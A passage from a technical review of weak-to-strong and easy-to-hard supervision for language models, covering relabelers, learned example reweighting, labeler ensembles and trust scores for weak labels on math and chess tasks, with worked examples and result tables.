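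Sun and colleagues also trained generators with reinforcement learning on problems of all levels, using scores from an evaluator trained only on easy problems. A 7-billion-parameter generator improved from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard problems. The same method with correct final answers for all levels, and no evaluator, reached only 10.7%. This is encouraging, but the gain from 12.2% to 14.9% is only seven problems, and accuracy on easy problems rose much more, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

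Such an evaluator doesn't always help. Another of their methods, iterative DPO, trains a generator on pairs of better and worse solutions. Adding hard problems, with pairs chosen partly by the easy-trained evaluator's scores, reduced accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The evaluator's errors were probably not the main cause, since accuracy was still only 12.2% when the hard problems also had correct final answers.

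Results on programming problems suggest that evaluators become less reliable as problems get harder. Sun and colleagues generated 16 programs for each problem and used an evaluator trained on introductory problems to choose one. Their figures for the larger model imply that, when at least one of the 16 programs was correct, the evaluator chose a correct one for 30 of 44 introductory problems, about 32 of 55 interview-level problems and 3 of 8 competition problems. Part of the decline may be because the harder problems had fewer correct programs to choose from.

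Choosing the best of several solutions is also easier than relabeling. An evaluator that scores a correct proof 0.4 and a flawed one 0.3 ranks them correctly, but a relabeler with the same scores and a threshold of 0.5 would mark both incorrect. Sun and colleagues mainly judged their evaluators by the answers they selected, so these results don't show how many hard solutions the evaluators would label correctly.

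### Experiments in which transfer fades

Burns and colleagues mainly trained strong models on weak labels, but in a separate experiment they trained models on correct labels for easy examples only. They used chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 of them, and tested whether the models could find the right first move in puzzles of all ratings.

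Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, and the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, though, the fine-tuned models did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. All the models had seen games by fairly strong players in pretraining. They may have learned things from those games that apply to hard puzzles, but training on easy puzzles didn't help them use any more of that knowledge.

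Burns and colleagues also tested language tasks, where they measured a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied only the maximum difficulty. Including harder examples generally increased accuracy, so training only on easy examples was usually worse, even with perfect labels. However, large models trained on easy examples often did well, and small models got worse when the training examples were too hard for them. In preliminary tests that used GPT-4's difficulty ratings, models transferred very well to hard questions, but Burns and colleagues caution that noisy ratings may have made the transfer look better than it was.

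Kordi and colleagues examined the effect of distance most closely, using their ten difficulty bins for each of six benchmarks. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models usually improved most on bins next to the training bin, and the gains shrank as the bins got further apart. When the gap was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below the model's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy without fine-tuning).

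On MMLU-Pro, for example, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins but much worse on the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy ones. But training on any ARC bin changed accuracy very little, and on GSM8K the Qwen models transferred moderately well while the Llama models mostly did not. Kordi and colleagues conclude that training data should cover a range of difficulties.

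They also compared their difficulty scores with human measures and found only weak correlations in most cases. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, and longer answers were associated with easier questions in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). A gold subset that people found easy to check may therefore contain some problems that are hard for language models, which would help a relabeler. But a model-based verifier may not make the most errors on the problems that people find hard.

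### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure difficulty. If human ratings correlate only weakly with difficulty for models, "easy" and "hard" sets based on those ratings will overlap in difficulty for models, and transfer between them will look good. Kordi and colleagues offer this as one reason earlier studies may have overestimated transfer. They also point out that using only two or three broad difficulty groups hides what happens across large gaps in difficulty. But human ratings can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues found similar transfer with a model-based measure, while Burns and colleagues found none on the hardest chess puzzles, whose ratings come from people.

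The result also depends on the baseline. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. Two invented models illustrate how much these comparisons can differ.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard questions, no examples | 40% | 58% |
| After training on easy examples | 54% | 57% |
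| After training on hard examples | 60% | 60% |
| Change due to easy examples | +14 points | −1 point |
| SGR | 70% | −50% |

After training on easy examples, the second model is more accurate than the first, but it looks like a failure by either score because it had so little left to gain. Instruction-tuned models have already been trained to answer questions, so much of the knowledge that a few easy examples could draw out may already be available. Kordi and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, whereas Hase and colleagues' main results come from a base model. But Hase and colleagues also tested a chat version of Llama 2 and report that their findings hold across models, so this difference is at most a partial explanation.

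The studies also differed greatly in how much they changed their models. Examples in a prompt don't alter the model at all, and a simple classifier leaves the underlying model intact. Kordi and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters in five passes through the data, which gives the model more opportunity to learn habits that work only on easy questions. The number of examples alone can't explain the difference between their study and that of Hase and colleagues. Hase and colleagues used 160 questions, while Kordi and colleagues' smallest bins contained about 76 and their largest about 1,200. The chess models were trained on far more examples, so for them the number of examples and the extent of the change to the model are both possible explanations.

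Research suggests that reinforcement learning transfers better from easy problems to harder ones than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares training methods on planning problems whose complexity can be counted. Training on simpler problems helped with more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. The most helpful method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns also solved some with four or five. Both tasks use the same procedure at every level of difficulty, which probably makes transfer easier.

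On competition math, leaving hard problems out of training can improve performance on them. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on MATH levels 1 to 3 solved 29.0% of level-4 problems, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. A random selection from all levels, matched in size to the easy set, did worse still, so the gain came from excluding hard problems rather than from training on fewer problems. But Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO on the hardest examples consistently beat GRPO on all examples. The two results may be compatible, because hard problems are useful only to models that sometimes solve them. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

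*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a different method, on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model on solutions the student writes. Training only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally gave worse results than training on a broad mixture, which agrees with Kordi and colleagues' advice.

In these 2026 studies, easy training data seems to work best when the model already has the relevant ability, when training changes the model only lightly or rewards correct results, and when the gap in difficulty is moderate. The studies make it less likely that easy data always fails or always succeeds, but they don't settle the disagreement, because none varies the measure of difficulty, the baseline and the training method together.

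### Task knowledge and the labeler's error pattern

All the easy-to-hard experiments above test whether a model can learn a task from easy examples with correct labels. A relabeler that also uses the weak label has to learn something else as well, namely how far to rely on that label. By Bayes' rule, if the verifier accepted a solution x, then

odds that x is correct = (odds from reading x alone) × TPR(x) / (1 − TNR(x))

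and if the verifier rejected it,

odds that x is correct = (odds from reading x alone) × (1 − TPR(x)) / TNR(x)

The first factor depends on the relabeler's knowledge of mathematics. The criteria for a valid proof are the same at every difficulty, so easy examples may be enough to elicit this knowledge. The second factor depends on the verifier's errors, which change with difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues found. Even a relabeler that retained everything it learned from easy gold labels would get this factor wrong.

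Burns and colleagues distinguish learning from correct labels on easy examples from learning from weak labels. With correct labels on easy examples, only the mix of questions changes between training and testing, and the relation between a question and its right answer stays the same. Weak labels themselves contain errors. Applying a relabeler trained on easy gold labels to hard weak labels involves both the change in questions and the label errors.

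Suppose, as in Case B, that the verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 on easy solutions, but 0.65 and 0.60 on hard ones. On easy solutions, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 9.5, and a rejection divides them by 18. On hard solutions, an acceptance should multiply the odds by only 1.6, and a rejection should divide them by only 1.7.

Suppose that, from reading the solution alone, the relabeler classifies 97% of easy solutions and 80% of hard ones correctly, and that its confidence matches these figures. If it gives a hard solution an 80% chance of being correct (odds of 4 to 1) but the verifier rejected that solution, the adjustment learned on easy problems cuts the probability to 18%, so the relabeler keeps the rejection. The right adjustment would lower the probability only to 70%, and the relabeler would reverse the rejection. The table gives the share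 of correct labels under each approach, assuming that half of the solutions in each group are correct and that the relabeler and the verifier err independently.

| | Easy solutions | Hard solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's labels | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Relabeler that reads only the solution | 97% | 80% |
| Relabeler that also uses the verifier's label, with error rates from easy solutions | 97% | 62.5% |
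| The same, with the right error rates for each group | 97% | 80% |

On hard solutions, the relabeler that learned the verifier's error rates on easy solutions does no better than the verifier, because it copies every label. Its own predictions are appropriately less confident there, so it gives more weight to the verifier's labels, even though the verifier is also less reliable on hard solutions. An overconfident relabeler would do better in this example because it would ignore the verifier, but overconfidence also leads to miscorrection when the relabeler's own prediction is wrong.

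Gold labels for easy solutions can't reveal this failure, however many there are, since all three relabelers score 97% on them.

Direct measurements show that labelers' errors change with difficulty, at least for the verifiers researchers have tested. There is less direct evidence that easy labels draw out existing knowledge. If they do, a handful of examples should be enough, and Hase and colleagues found that ten often were. Models with little pretraining should also transfer poorly, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy examples than on hard ones. But if easy examples drew out knowledge equally well at every difficulty, SGR should not fall from 74% to 57% when the examples get easier, and models should not drop below their zero-shot accuracy on distant bins. Task knowledge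 therefore seems to transfer over moderate gaps in difficulty, but not over arbitrarily large ones.

These studies test the two halves separately. None of them trains a relabeler on easy examples with both weak and gold labels and then measures it on hard ones. A team could run a version of this test by training two relabelers on the same easy gold subset, one with the verifier's labels as input and one without, and comparing them on hard problems with whole-number answers. With 300 solutions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like the one between 80% and 62.5% in the table. If the relabeler without weak labels is more accurate on the hard problems, the verifier's error pattern has probably changed, and the team should leave the weak label out of the relabeler's input for those problems. If both do badly, the relabelers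 lack the knowledge to judge hard solutions, and leaving out the weak label won't help.

Leaving out the weak label discards useful information when the verifier is good. If the relabeler could judge only 85% of easy solutions correctly from reading them, its labels would be less accurate than the verifier's own, which are 92.5% correct. A team could use the weak label only on easy problems, but it would then have to decide which problems count as easy.

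## Example weights learned from an easy gold set

Learned reweighting keeps the weak labels and searches for example weights that make the trained model do well on the gold subset. The weights therefore depend on what that subset contains.

### How learned reweighting works

Suppose there are N pool examples and M gold examples. Learned reweighting solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem trains a model θ on the pool with given weights w:

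θ*(w) = the θ that minimizes the sum over i = 1 … N of wᵢ × (loss of θ on pool example i)

The outer problem chooses the weights:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimizes (1/M) × the sum over j = 1 … M of (loss of θ*(w) on gold example j)

An exact solution would require training a new model for every set of weights. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, approximate it by choosing new weights at every training step. For each pool example in a small batch, the program computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that example's loss fastest. Training on the example moves the parameters a small distance η the opposite way, which changes the average gold loss by about

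−η × (gᵢ · g_gold)

where g_gold is the gradient of the gold loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the example also lowers the gold loss. The example then gets a weight proportional to the dot product. If the dot product is negative, training on the example would raise the gold loss, and its weight is zero. The program scales the weights to sum to one and takes the real training step with them. All this takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

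Ren and colleagues tested reweighting on CIFAR-10 photos after changing 40% of the labels to a single "background" category. With ten clean images per category as the gold subset, reweighting reached 86.7% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 59.5%, or 82.8% when followed by fine-tuning on the clean images. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over all categories, reweighting reached 86.9%, but random example weights reached 86.1%, so the gold images contributed little.

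*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) learns a weighting function instead of a separate weight for each example. As *CMW-Net* (2022) explains, the function is a small network, tuned on the gold subset, that takes an example's training loss as input and outputs its weight. Two examples with the same loss therefore get the same weight, even if one has a wrong label and the other is correctly labeled but hard.

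Similar methods now select training data for language models, although *DataFlex* (2026) notes that computing a signal for every example takes more resources as models and datasets grow. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes selecting examples whose gradients align with those of a validation set throughout training. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) weights synthetic dialogues by how much they help on real ones, which beat unweighted training in every environment tested. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a small trusted validation set to weight a large, noisy one. All three rely on validation data that represent the model's intended task, and easy gold examples can't represent hard problems in this way.

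### What an easy gold subset rewards

Ren and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels reduce the weight of examples with a high training loss, because their labels are probably wrong, while methods for rare categories increase it, because the model still has to learn those examples. They argue that choosing between these rules requires an unbiased validation set. An easy gold subset favors the first rule because it contains no hard examples that have a high loss despite a correct label.

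Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, proved that with unlimited data and flexible enough models, learned reweighting is equivalent to training on the validation distribution. When the pool covers everything in the gold subset, the weights that achieve this are

weight(x, label) = P_gold(x, label) / P_pool(x, label)

An olympiad proof of a kind absent from the gold subset gets a weight of zero, whether its weak label is right or wrong. If the student can learn easy and hard problems separately, other weights for such proofs could give the same gold loss, so the gold loss contains no information about which hard labels to trust.

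Real students use many of the same parameters for easy and hard problems, so easy gold examples affect the weights of hard examples, sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose a student scores each solution as θ₁a + θ₂b and accepts it if the score is positive. Feature a is 1 if the solution writes out its routine steps and −1 if it skips them. Feature b measures how well the solution proves its key lemma, from −2 to 2, and is 0 for easy problems, which have no lemma. On easy problems, the correct solutions write out their routine steps and the incorrect ones skip them. On hard problems, the correct solutions come from experts who skip routine steps but prove the lemma (a = −1, b = 2), while the incorrect ones write out every routine step but don't prove the lemma (a = 1, b = −2).

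With logistic loss and both parameters at zero, the gradient is −½(a, b) for a solution labeled correct and ½(a, b) for one labeled incorrect. Every easy gold example has the gradient (−0.5, 0). If a quarter of the gold examples are hard, the average gold gradient is (−0.25, −0.25).

| Solution and weak label | Gradient | Dot product, all gold examples easy | Dot product, a quarter of gold examples hard |
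|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct, accepted | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Easy, correct, rejected | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Hard, correct, accepted | (0.5, −1) | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Hard, correct, rejected | (−0.5, 1) | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Hard, incorrect, accepted | (−0.5, 1) | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Hard, incorrect, rejected | (0.5, −1) | −0.25 | 0.125 |

When all the gold examples are easy, the method keeps the right labels on easy solutions but the wrong labels on hard ones. Using hard examples for a quarter of the gold set fixes this.

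The features in this example were chosen to conflict. If correct hard solutions also showed their routine steps, easy gold examples would give the right hard labels a positive weight. Language models often apply what they learn from easy examples to moderately harder ones, so the weights may often transfer too. A few hard gold examples might also be enough to correct the weights. In one image test, Ren and colleagues cut the clean set to 15 images and accuracy fell by only about 2%, though they did not select those images by difficulty.

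Easy gold examples also stop providing a useful signal sooner. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that in very wide networks, under certain assumptions, reweighting goes through three phases. First, the weights of correctly labeled examples rise to one and those of mislabeled examples fall to zero. The weights of mislabeled examples then stay at zero while the gold loss falls. Finally, when the gold loss is close to zero, approximation errors dominate the updates, and mislabeled examples can regain weight.

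The signal fades because each update is proportional to the model's remaining errors on the gold examples. In the example above, once θ₁ reaches 5, the student assigns 99.3% probability to the right label on every easy gold solution, and the gold gradient has shrunk to about 1/75 of its original size. With an easy gold subset, the signal could fade before the student has learned much about hard problems. But in an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that the weights of mislabeled images drifted up only slightly and slowly. The first phase may matter more, because hard examples can get the wrong weights from the start. The proof's simplest form excludes this possibility through the assumption that every example resembles the gold examples of its own class and not those of the other class, which is false for an example that is itself a proof with one subtle gap.

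Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It compares an example's features with those of the gold examples and doesn't use the model's errors on them, so its signal doesn't fade in the same way. It reached 74.2% on Clothing1M, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. But it still relies on similarity to the gold examples, so it doesn't solve the problem of hard examples that resemble none of them.

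### Comparing easy, random and hard validation sets

Jain and colleagues tested how the difficulty of the validation set affects learned reweighting. They first trained an ordinary image classifier and computed a margin for each image, which is the probability of the labeled category minus the highest probability of any other category. An image with a probability of 0.90 for its labeled category and 0.05 for the next most likely has a margin of 0.85, while one with 0.30 for its labeled category and 0.60 for another has a margin of −0.30. They used the images with the highest margins as the easy validation set, those with the lowest margins as the hard one, and a random sample as a third. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining images, weighting each image with a second network that they tuned on the validation set.

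The table gives accuracy on separate test images, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Easy validation | Random validation | Hard validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Aircraft | 80.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.3 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| ImageNet-100 (photos) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-1K (photos) | 75.7 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
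| Oxford-IIIT (pets) | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Hard validation was best on every dataset, averaging 1.1 percentage points above ordinary training and 1.6 above easy validation. Easy validation was worse than random on every dataset except Aircraft, and worse than ordinary training on six of the seven. The order was the same for a larger pretrained model on ImageNet-1K, which scored 83.2% with easy validation, 83.9% with random and 85.1% with hard, compared with 84.1% for ordinary training.

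Jain and colleagues also tested four datasets whose test images differ from the training images, for example because they come from different hospitals or camera locations. Hard validation was again the best of the three kinds of validation set on all four datasets, and easy validation was worse than ordinary training on three of them. The exception was iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos, where easy validation (72.1%) beat both random validation (71.5%) and ordinary training (71.3%).

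Another experiment suggests that a small number of hard gold examples may be more useful as validation data than as training data. Jain and colleagues used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, as the validation set for a classifier trained on photos. This raised accuracy on other renditions from 46.1% to 49.1% and on photos from 75.7% to 76.1%. Adding renditions to the training data instead raised accuracy on renditions only to 47.4% and lowered accuracy on photos to 74.9%. However, harder validation images are not always better. Using only images that the first classifier had got wrong gave results 0.7% to 1.5% worse than the best method in the study, which learns the split between training and validation images.

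It is unclear how far these results apply to weak labels on math solutions. All the experiments used images, and the margin measures difficulty for one classifier, not for people. Most of the datasets also had mostly correct labels, so reweighting had few errors to remove. If the pool had many wrong labels, the benefit of removing errors on easy examples could outweigh the harm from an easy gold subset, and reweighting could still beat ordinary training.

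Wrong labels also make the margin a poor way to find hard examples, for the same reason that wrong answer keys distort rankings by pass rate. If 10% of the labels in a pool are wrong, the 10% of examples with the lowest margins could be mostly mislabeled easy ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by margin is not competitive when label noise is very high. A team with weak labels would therefore need hard examples whose labels it had checked, such as olympiad problems with whole-number answers.

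### Weighting labelers instead of examples

When several weak models label the same hard questions, a team can give more weight to the better labelers. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) computes these weights on easy gold examples. The method adapts boosting, which trains weak models one after another, emphasizes the examples that earlier models got wrong, and gives more accurate models a larger vote.

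EnsemW2S starts with equal weights on all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the easy gold answers. In each round, it samples tokens according to their weights, fine-tunes a new copy of the weak model on them, and measures the copy's weighted error rate ε. If ε is no lower than ε_pre, the error rate of the weak model before fine-tuning, the process stops. Otherwise, the new labeler gets the weight

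α = ln((1 − ε) / ε) + ln(ε_pre / (1 − ε_pre))

The second term keeps α positive whenever fine-tuning has reduced the error rate. EnsemW2S then multiplies the weight of each token the labeler got wrong by e^α and rescales all the token weights to sum to one. After at most five rounds, the labelers answer the hard questions together. To generate each token, EnsemW2S multiplies each labeler's predicted probabilities by its α, adds up the results, and samples from the total. For multiple-choice questions, it picks the option closest to the generated answer. The strong student trains on these answers and the easy gold examples.

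Agrawal and colleagues used ARC (school science), Quartz (questions about how one quantity affects another) and math-mc (multiple-choice math). Math-mc comes with difficulty ratings. For the other two, they repeatedly trained a small model on part of the data, tested it on the rest, and counted the questions it most often got wrong as hard. The weak models had 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. The table gives percent accuracy on hard questions. It omits the labelers' math-mc scores because the published tables give conflicting values.

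| | ARC | Quartz | Math-mc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak labeler | 43.0 | 81.0 | – |
| Weighted ensemble | 45.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Student, easy gold labels only | 45.4 | 82.5 | 49.0 |
| Student, with one labeler's hard labels | 45.4 | 83.3 | 55.9 |
| Student, with the ensemble's hard labels | 46.7 | 85.7 | 59.7 |
| Student, with hard gold labels | 51.2 | 87.5 | 60.9 |

Using the ensemble instead of one labeler improved the student by 1.3 points on ARC, 2.4 on Quartz and 3.9 on math-mc. The student still trailed one trained on hard gold labels by 4.5, 1.8 and 1.2 points. When Agrawal and colleagues split the same datasets at random instead of by difficulty, the gap was less than one point on all three. On ARC, hard questions labeled by a single weak model added nothing to what the student learned from easy gold labels.

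### Whether labeler weights still fit on hard questions

Weights based on easy questions can be badly wrong for hard ones. Suppose labeler A correctly marks 95% of easy solutions and 55% of hard ones, while B and C each correctly mark 80% of easy solutions and 70% of hard ones. The standard boosting formula, which has only the first term of α (sometimes halved), gives A a weight of 2.94 and B and C 1.39 each, based on their accuracy on easy solutions. A therefore outvotes B and C even when both disagree with it. The table shows the accuracy of the combined vote if the three err independently.

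| | Easy solutions | Hard solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from easy solutions | 95% | 55% |
| Equal weights | 94% | 72% |

EnsemW2S is less exposed to this problem because its second term makes the weights more equal. In tests with smaller models, Agrawal and colleagues report weights (α) between about 8.7 and 11.7. Doubling a labeler's odds of being right adds only 0.69 to a weight of 10, so the ranking of the labelers has little effect on the combined answer.

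Agrawal and colleagues compared EnsemW2S with an equal vote of five models. On hard Quartz questions, the equal vote scored 76.0%, compared with 81.0% for a single model and 82.0% for EnsemW2S. Leaving out poor models may explain more of the gap between EnsemW2S and the equal vote than the weights do, because EnsemW2S chose the number of models using easy validation questions, while the equal vote always used five.

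They don't report each labeler's accuracy on hard questions next to its weight, so their results can't show directly whether the ranking holds. The closest evidence is the accuracy of the smaller models' labels for the hard training questions, across 15 pairings of weak and strong models. On Quartz, the ensemble's labels were less accurate than a single model's in 12 of the 15. With a random split, they were less accurate in only 8. On ARC, the ensemble's labels for hard questions were more accurate in 11 of the 15. Most of the differences are small, and many of these models performed close to chance. The results therefore suggest only that an ensemble fitted on easy questions doesn't reliably label hard ones better than a single model does.

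Even on Quartz, students trained on the ensemble's labels did better in 13 of the 15 pairings. This may be because the ensemble's mistakes were less consistent and so harder to learn, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

They also tried standard boosting, without the second term, on science questions with yes-or-no labels. The student's accuracy improved by an average of 6.5% with a random split but only 3% with an easy-to-hard split. So some of the benefit remained despite the change in difficulty, even though these weights depended more on the labelers' error rates on easy examples.

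A team can check the ranking with a small number of hard gold labels. With 200 hard solutions that have whole-number answers, the margin of error for the difference between labelers A and B would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to detect that B is better on hard problems. Without hard gold labels, equal weights are safer if the labelers' error rates on easy examples differ widely. Another option is to adjust the weights while the student trains, as the RAVEN method does.

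## Trust scores that predict which weak labels are correct

A trust function estimates, before the student trains, how likely each weak label is to be correct, whereas learned reweighting scores a label by its effect on the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues fitted trust functions on competition problems and used them to select labels for harder ones. Their study is the most direct test of whether a filter fitted on easy gold labels works on hard examples, and the strongest evidence that it can.

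### How the math experiments worked

The weak labelers were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each weak label was a model's final answer to a problem. The labeler first answered problems from MATH, which have gold answers. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each response, which can carry information about the problem, the reasoning and the answer. They trained a small network to predict from this hidden state whether the answer was right.

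The labeler then answered problems from Omni-MATH, the olympiad set, and the trust function scored each answer without using the gold answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answers, between 416 and 561 depending on the labeler, and trained a student on them with GRPO, rewarding attempts that matched the kept answer. They tested the student on AIME. Scoring takes little extra compute because the labeler already computes the hidden states while answering.

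AUC and calibration error measure how good the trust scores are. AUC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. It is the average gap between score and accuracy over groups of labels with similar scores, weighted by group size. For example, if labels that score about 0.80 are right only 65% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.15.

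On Omni-MATH, the trust functions had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83 and calibration errors of 0.08 to 0.11. Nearly one in three of the kept labels was wrong, yet students trained on them did almost as well on AIME as students trained on gold labels. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Labeler → student | Purity | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Gold labels | Recovery |
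|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B → 4B | 69% | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 92.5% |
| 1.7B → 8B | 69% | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 91.0% |
| 4B → 8B | 68% | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 91.7% |
| 8B → 8B | 73% | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 89.2% |

### What recovery measures

Recovery, in the last column, resembles PGR but measures improvement over the untrained student:

recovery = (student on weak labels − student before training) / (student on gold labels − student before training)

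The 1.7B labeler solves only 4.3% of AIME problems and the untrained 4B student solves 10.9%, so the student would already have a PGR of 36%. Its recovery is zero until its accuracy improves. After training on trusted labels, its PGR is 95% and its recovery is 92.5%, so recovery is the stricter measure here.

Recovery is more lenient than PGR in another respect. It compares the student trained on trusted labels with a student trained on the same number of gold-labeled examples, whereas the ceiling in PGR normally comes from gold labels for the whole training set. If gold labels for all the Omni-MATH problems would have raised the 4B student to 26%, the trusted labels would have recovered only 74% of that improvement.

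Most of the recovery doesn't depend on the trust function. Randomly chosen weak labels recovered between 73% and 85%, and for the 8B student the filter added only 0.6 or 0.7 points of accuracy. Students trained on trusted labels differed significantly from those trained on gold labels in two of the four cases, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no such test against random labels. The random baseline is fairly strong, though, because it takes a set number of problems from each difficulty level, based on how often the labeler was right at that level. The researchers used gold labels both to set those numbers and to decide how many answers to keep, so a team with no gold labels for hard problems couldn't do either.

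Qwen students may also make weak labels look better than they are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with spurious rewards and Llama models were less susceptible, so they also tested a Llama student. They used Gemma 3 1B as the labeler, fitted the trust function on GSM8K, and applied it to the harder MATH problems. Training on 500 random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on the 500 most trusted labels raised it to 51.1%, so the gain clearly came from the filter. Gold labels raised accuracy to 51.7%, which puts the recovery at 89% (the paper gives 92%).

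The paper is inconsistent about which dataset Gemma's 95% purity comes from. One table lists it under Omni-MATH and another under MATH, while in the description of the experiment, the trust function is fitted on GSM8K and applied to MATH. MATH is more plausible, since Gemma solves about 44% of the problems in a standard MATH test set, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence about olympiad problems.

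### Why purity and AUC are hard to compare

Purity depends on how many of the weak labels are correct, just as the share of correct solutions among those a verifier accepts depends on how many of all the solutions are correct. Weak labels are correct less often on hard examples, so purity measured on easy examples will overestimate purity on hard ones, even if the trust function transfers perfectly.

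For chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues fitted and applied the trust function on puzzles from the same source. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.93, the calibration error was about 0.02, and the purity was 93% to 95%. These figures are all better than on Omni-MATH, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to transfer. The math trust function's results on held-out MATH problems would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report them.

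Some of the best transfer results are probably inflated. A trust function fitted on training questions from MMLU had AUCs above 0.99 on ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions. But MMLU's training collection of about 100,000 questions draws on older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been fitted on many of the same questions and answers. The AUCs for the same labeler were lower on two other datasets, at 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA.

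### Ranking can transfer when calibration doesn't

A filter that keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels uses only the order of the scores. Suppose that labels scoring 0.9 and 0.5 are right 90% and 50% of the time on easy problems, but 60% and 20% of the time on hard ones. The filter still selects the labels most likely to be right. But a team that kept every hard-problem label scoring 0.9, expecting 90% of them to be right, would get 60%. A team that multiplied each label's training loss by its score would give the hard-problem labels too much weight.

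Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found this pattern with correctness probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. (A trust function is a correctness probe whose output is used to select labels.) They applied the probes to the intermediate answers that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reached while working on a problem.

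| Probe fitted on | Applied to | AUC | AUC of a probe fitted on the target dataset | Calibration error | The same for a probe fitted on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | AIME | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Going from MATH to AIME lowered AUC by only 0.04 but nearly tripled the calibration error. The larger step from GSM8K to AIME worsened the ranking as well.

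Conversely, a trust score can be well calibrated but poor at separating correct labels from incorrect ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues fitted a trust function on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, where its calibration error was only 0.03 but its AUC was 0.56. This can happen because a score that assigns every label the labeler's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between labels.

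A small set of hard gold labels can correct the calibration of trust scores but not their ranking. Recalibration usually replaces each score with the share of correct labels observed at that score, which leaves the order nearly unchanged. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that no correction of a model's confidence scores raised AUC by more than 0.001 on a very hard medical question set.

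The best choice of score can depend on whether it is used to rank answers or to estimate the probability that each is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar math benchmarks after training to improve its calibration. A probe ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence did (an AUC of 0.93 against 0.87), but after recalibration the stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125 against 0.143).

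### The filter keeps mostly easy examples

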